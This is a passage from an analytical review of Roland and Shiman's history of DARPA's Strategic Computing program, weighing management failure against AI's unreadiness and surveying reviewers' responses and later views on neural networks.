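These checks work well for dates, contracts and test results but less well for motives, because colleagues can share a mistaken or flattering memory. The evidence that Cooper moved the program out of Kahn's office, for example, is much stronger than the evidence for why he did it.

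### Why, how and what

Roland and Shiman organise their concluding chapter around three questions. One is "Why?", and they answer that the program arose because four things came together: Kahn's belief that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready to advance, Reagan's military spending, the Japanese challenge, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They decline to guess whether the program would have happened if one had been missing.

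Under "How?", Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program. DARPA had seven directors, one of them temporary, during the program's ten years, which made it harder to manage. Some of the schemes hardly qualified as schemes, such as DARPA's general preference for risky research or the plan Kahn kept in his head. Roland and Shiman think most highly of Squires's approach. He gave small grants to new ideas and larger ones only as a design was shown to scale. He also liked to change one component of a machine at a time to see what each change did. Even so, they conclude that the program "was managed erratically".

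Roland and Shiman describe what Strategic Computing achieved as a list of useful parts. DARPA supported a service that made chips cheaply for university researchers, and it also supported parallel computers that worked but were very hard to program. Speech recognition, natural language and the navy's planning software did well. Computer networking was the major omission.

Roland and Shiman also judge that Strategic Computing probably spent its money as well as any government research program and better than most, though they offer no comparison to support this. They are harsher about how it ended. DARPA let the program lapse on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked what the billion dollars had bought. They argue that agencies have to exaggerate to win money for ambitious research and then hide their failures, so Congress should require a post-mortem whenever it funds a project on this scale.

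### Bad management or missing ideas?

Roland and Shiman conclude that the program "failed for want of connection". By connection they mean that the people share a goal, the components work together and the products reach users. This explanation assumes that the necessary parts existed, or would have existed with steady support, and that nobody put them together.

There is plenty of evidence for the book's verdict. Kahn and Cooper never settled their dispute over whether the technology or its applications should drive the program, and their successors kept changing the plan. Some researchers waited for components that never arrived, while others finished work for applications that DARPA had cancelled. In 1991 DARPA split its computing office into separate software and hardware offices.

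The alternative is that nobody in the 1980s knew how to build some of the parts, in which case better coordination could not have saved the program. The book contains strong evidence for this too. Computers became much faster, but this did not produce general-purpose expert systems or vision, and Roland and Shiman call software the "weak link throughout the program". Speech recognition succeeded and vision did not, although both had the same directors and went through the same budget cuts. Management may account for a little of the difference, because speech researchers had common tests to measure their progress. But Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vans did not have to give constant demonstrations as the land vehicle did, and according to Roland and Shiman, as of 2002 none of them could do what the 1983 plan had promised.

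On their last page they come close to accepting this second explanation. They agree with Cooper that managers can plan a project like the Apollo spacecraft, because its components are in hand or within reach. But researchers have to invent their components first, and "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance". They find it hard to see how Strategic Computing could have succeeded.

That is hard to reconcile with the claim that it failed for lack of connection. Roland and Shiman get around this by treating a component that nobody could build as one that "did not connect". But if connection covers missing inventions as well as poor coordination, almost any failure counts as a failure to connect, and the word doesn't explain much. Their best argument is that AI wasn't ready, though they present coordination as the main explanation.

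The writer Gwern Branwen makes this objection forcefully in *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on the book. Branwen thinks historians explain events too readily through people, and that the managers had little to do with the main failures. Branwen argues that expert systems and robot vehicles disappointed because the problems were hard or needed computing power that did not exist, and that "it's harder to fake a robot not running into trees" than to fake results in medicine or psychology. Expert systems still didn't scale up after processors became thousands of times faster. Branwen reads Roland and Shiman as agreeing in the end, "somewhat reluctantly", and their last page supports that reading.

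This explains why DARPA did not have intelligent machines by 1993, but it doesn't show that the managers got as much as they could for the money. Although better management would not have produced the promised scout, researchers might have used the land vehicle for more work on vision if they had had fewer demonstrations to prepare for.

### The same goal under other managers

Programs with similar aims but different managers can help separate the two explanations. Japan's Fifth Generation project had its own officials and companies, and did not have to deal with Kahn, Cooper or Congress. Roland and Shiman report that it improved Japan's computing infrastructure but did not put Japan ahead of the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. Branwen adds that, according to most Western assessments, the project was a failure, or at least not a very productive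 investment.

The Japanese project's disappointing results are what you would expect if AI wasn't ready. But that project also relied on programs that reason with explicit logical rules, so the results may reflect a weakness in that approach rather than in all approaches to AI.

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American computer and chip companies had formed to share research, would make another good comparison because it answered to companies rather than to Congress. Craig Fields became its president in 1990, after the Bush administration removed him as director of DARPA for supporting an American company too openly. In their conclusion, though, Roland and Shiman only list MCC among the organisations that deserve some credit for the American lead, alongside Microsoft and the entertainment industry. They don't say what it achieved in AI, so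 the comparison cannot help decide between the explanations.

### The reviewers

Jonathan Bowen, a professor of computing at South Bank University in London, also objected to the lack of comparisons. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), his review for *Times Higher Education*, he called the book useful but "very inward looking". He noted that it leaves out Alvey and Esprit, the British and European research programs of the same decade.

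Bowen also found it odd that a program Kahn had started neglected networking. He wondered what might have happened if DARPA had backed networks instead of AI, given that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web with almost no money. Roland and Shiman had already called networking the program's "great lacuna". However, DARPA continued to fund network research outside Strategic Computing, and if Berners-Lee needed so little money, more might not have brought the web sooner.

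John Alic was more critical in *Computer technology* (2003), his review for *Issues in Science and Technology*. After more than 300 pages he was "left unsure what to make of the program itself", and he complained that Roland and Shiman never state a plain verdict. They do state one, but then argue for a different one, so his confusion is understandable. He also wanted to know what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after the program. Without those figures, readers cannot check the claim that Strategic Computing was better value than most government research.

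Alic found errors as well. Roland and Shiman write that Reagan practically doubled defence spending in his first year, but the increase was 18 percent, or 9 percent after inflation. They also seem unaware that the Pentagon had given another program a near-monopoly on research into silicon chips. Alic says most observers thought this was why DARPA turned to gallium arsenide. If so, the argument that the new chips would survive a nuclear blast may have served partly to justify a choice that DARPA had little alternative but to make.

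Despite all this, Alic thought it misleading to call the program a failure, because new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field and only ten had passed. That was a reasonable defence in 2003, but by 2013 the full 20 years had passed.

James Cortada, a historian of computing who worked at IBM, blamed management. In his 2003 *Business History Review* article, which a blog reposted in 2012, he argued that turnover at the top and a failure to set priorities had wasted the program's chances. He quoted Roland and Shiman's remark that the managers "produced a camel instead of a horse", but did not consider whether anyone could have done better. He also praised Roland and Shiman for apparently examining all the relevant material, although Roland uses much of the preface to explain that they couldn't.

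### What later writers took from it

Azoulay and colleagues used the book in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), a study of how DARPA funds research. In a passage that Branwen quotes, they describe Roland and Shiman as the only academics they know of to have had internal access to DARPA's archives. They argue that DARPA's model works by giving program managers the freedom to design programs and choose projects, and they cite the book on the managers' role as "connectors". The book is awkward evidence for this argument because its main conclusion is that the connections failed.

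Writing for national security readers in 2020, Salisbury used the same history to warn the Pentagon against promising too much for grand AI projects. She accepts that speech and language research produced real benefits but thinks they were small compared with the cost and the original goals. Her advice is sensible but hard to follow, since an official who promised Congress less than Cooper did might not have gotten the program funded.

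*The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (2026) is much more generous to the program. It credits the program with outlining the framework for the following decades' advances in computer science, and it traces Apple's assistant Siri to a later DARPA project. Roland and Shiman, whom it cites, claim less, crediting the program with important advances in components. The program's plan listed speech and reasoning among its goals, but it did not necessarily cause every later success in those fields.

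### The judgment on neural networks

In their introduction, Roland and Shiman briefly mention "the new connectionism", a revival in the late 1980s of attempts to model computing on the brain's network of nerve cells. They write that it influenced the program but "lost salience" before the program ended. A neural network is made of many simple units joined by links of adjustable strength. Programmers give it examples and have the computer adjust the links until the answers improve, instead of writing rules for it.

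The dismissal was already doubtful for 1993, when Carnegie Mellon was using neural networks to steer its vehicles. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that run on chips with thousands of parallel processors.

More support from DARPA in the 1980s would not necessarily have produced such systems. Branwen cites three reasons given by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field: computers then were thousands of times too slow, the collections of examples were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some details of the networks wrong. On a computer a thousand times too slow, a week's training would take 19 years. Jacob Schwartz picked the right technology when he funded neural networks as head of ISTO, but the funding came decades too early to produce today's results.

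This history reflects better on Kahn than the book does. Faster machines did little for expert systems, as Schwartz had expected, but neural networks keep improving with more computing power and data. Kahn's premise that AI needed more computing power held once researchers had a method that could use it.

Strategic Computing's best-known parallel computer, the Connection Machine, had up to about 65,000 very simple processors. Modern chips have fewer, far more powerful processors, but Branwen points out that neural networks can work with very crude arithmetic, which could make the two designs more alike.

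Roland and Shiman also wrote in 2002 that AI still "can't do what SC promised", but machines that see, hear, speak and reason are now in everyday use. Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office before Schwartz, had said that there was "no single universal mechanism for problem solving", a view that expert systems supported. Branwen replies that one type of neural network can both pick out the objects in an image and translate between languages.
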